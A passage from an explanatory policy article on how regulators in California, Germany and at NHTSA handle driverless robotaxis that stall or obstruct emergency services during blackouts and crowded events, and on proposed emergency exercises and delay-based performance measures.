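Germany gives more of the responsibility to a particular person. Under its 2021 act, the technical supervisor can approve manoeuvres that break traffic rules. When a car stops itself in a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must also promptly contact any passengers and start whatever measures are necessary to make the traffic safe. An authority must also approve the area where the cars operate.

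California requires a company to describe how it will deal with a car in a minimal risk condition, including who is responsible. Unlike the German act, it does not itself give anyone a duty to the surrounding traffic. The German act, however, sets no deadline in seconds or minutes. It also requires the car to refuse dangerous manoeuvres, which guards against moving too soon. No German robotaxi fleet has been nearly as large as Waymo's, so there is little evidence of how the supervisors would cope with hundreds of stopped cars.

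### Whether the blackout called for new rules

The California Public Utilities Commission had opened a rulemaking on robotaxi passenger service, R.25-08-013, four months before the blackout. In January 2026 the Commission asked what had gone wrong and whether it should consider other safety issues. Waymo answered that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for the Commission to address in that proceeding. The company argued that its cars had handled the vast majority of dark traffic lights and that it had already identified improvements.

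Waymo has a reasonable case. It changed its alerts and its handling of blackout areas within six weeks, while the DMV took a year to go from its first published draft to final rules. A detailed rule about how cars should confirm dark traffic lights could have been out of date before it took effect. It might also have forced other companies to copy a procedure that suited only Waymo's cars.

City officials reply that a voluntary fix is hard to check. San Francisco told the Commission that its records could not fully show how the cars had affected emergency services, though they included three events that directly affected the fire department. The city also pays costs that do not appear in Waymo's accounts, such as dispatchers' time. Smith argues that first responders in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are effectively subsidizing self-driving cars.

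The July fireworks jam strengthened the city's case because a fix for dark traffic lights could not have prevented it. Later that month, Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to the state's transportation secretary that "regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough", KQED reported. He wants companies to prove that their cars can handle large crowds and changing traffic patterns before deploying them. Waymo responded that it had successfully supported other major events, including World Cup games.

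Rules about results, such as a limit on how long a working car may block a lane, would avoid most of Waymo's objection. The limit would apply whether the cause was a blackout or fireworks, and the company could choose the remedy. But it could lead companies to make cars move too soon unless they were also allowed to meet it by sending a crew.

Meanwhile, Waymo's service has continued to grow. In August, while its rulemaking was still open, the California Public Utilities Commission (2026) approved Waymo's updated safety plan for a larger part of the state and a new vehicle. In September, Commissioner Baker's *Track 1A Decision* (2026) proposed a ruling on part of that rulemaking. The proposal would take effect only if the commissioners vote for it.

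Some cities want their own powers over self-driving cars. Lurie has little authority over the cars even in San Francisco. *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026) reports that San Diego transportation officials called for more local control after the freeway ban and an incident at a trolley station. Local officials know which streets an ambulance needs, but a single trip can cross several cities, and different driving rules in each would be hard to follow. Local control would be easier to manage for road closures and major events than for how a car chooses a gap in traffic.

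### The federal demand

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA wrote to developers of driverless cars about interference with emergency services, according to Holland & Knight (2026). NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* describes a "clear pattern" of cars driving into emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, or failing to respond to flashing lights, flares and cones. The agency told developers to focus on the problem immediately and planned to meet them by the end of the month.

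NHTSA's letter makes a demand backed by the agency's existing powers but sets no new standard. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that the agency did not identify any incidents or name the companies, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the cars were too cautious and how many were not cautious enough.

A hurried fix could make the cars less safe. Some of Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses to keep out of the way, and a car told to clear a path for an ambulance could pull into a crosswalk. NHTSA's complaint covers both blocking ambulances and driving through emergency scenes, so a company that fixed the first by doing the second would not satisfy it.

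The agency has also begun work on national performance standards for self-driving cars. These could eventually cover remote assistance, though the letter does not single it out. Markey (2026) asked NHTSA in March to investigate remote assistance because companies' policies and staff qualifications vary widely.

### Planning for emergencies

Smith and fellow legal scholar Matt Wansley have called for emergency plans that assume several things will fail at once. A city could lose its mobile networks while stalled cars block the roads, remote staff and recovery crews are overwhelmed, and many residents depend on robotaxis to leave. Smith and Wansley want developers, regulators and local officials to plan together, since local officials are often well informed but have little power.

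A federal advisory committee on transportation made similar recommendations in late 2024, before the government disbanded it. Smith quotes its call for "break-the-glass plans for emergencies" and for studying how a loss of skills or labour could affect an evacuation. If most people stopped driving, for example, a city might have plenty of vehicles but too few people who could drive them if the software couldn't.

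California's rules now require companies to describe how they test their emergency plans, for example through simulations or practice runs. SFMTA objects to relying on descriptions, because every applicant will say that its system works. A joint exercise would be more convincing. The city could switch a few traffic lights to flashing red at night, send an electronic message closing a street, and time how long the cars take to clear it. This would take some staff time and delay traffic a little, but it could reveal a jammed phone line before an ambulance crew needs to use it.

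An exercise that measured only speed could reward unsafe driving, so observers should also record whether cars cut across cones, ignored officers or forced anyone to brake.

### Judging companies on delay

SFMTA also suggested that if its proposed monthly reports showed a company had a poor record of answering emergency calls, the company should have to improve before adding cars or expanding to new areas. A regulator could set a similar condition based on the delay caused by stalled cars, measured in vehicle-minutes per 1,000 miles.

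Penalizing every delay would be risky. If a fine doubled the cost of each wait, a planner that factored in the fine would accept twice the crash risk at every turn. At a busy left turn, the car could pull out in front of somebody to save a few seconds.

Counting only stops of two minutes or more would avoid most of this. Few ordinary waits for a gap last that long, and a company can shorten longer stops by answering sooner, parking cars earlier or sending a crew. The regulator would still need to exclude justified waits, such as for a crowd or a police officer, and publish near misses and crashes alongside the delays. It should count blocked ambulances and fire engines separately, using emergency services' records, because a company may not know that its car was in the way.
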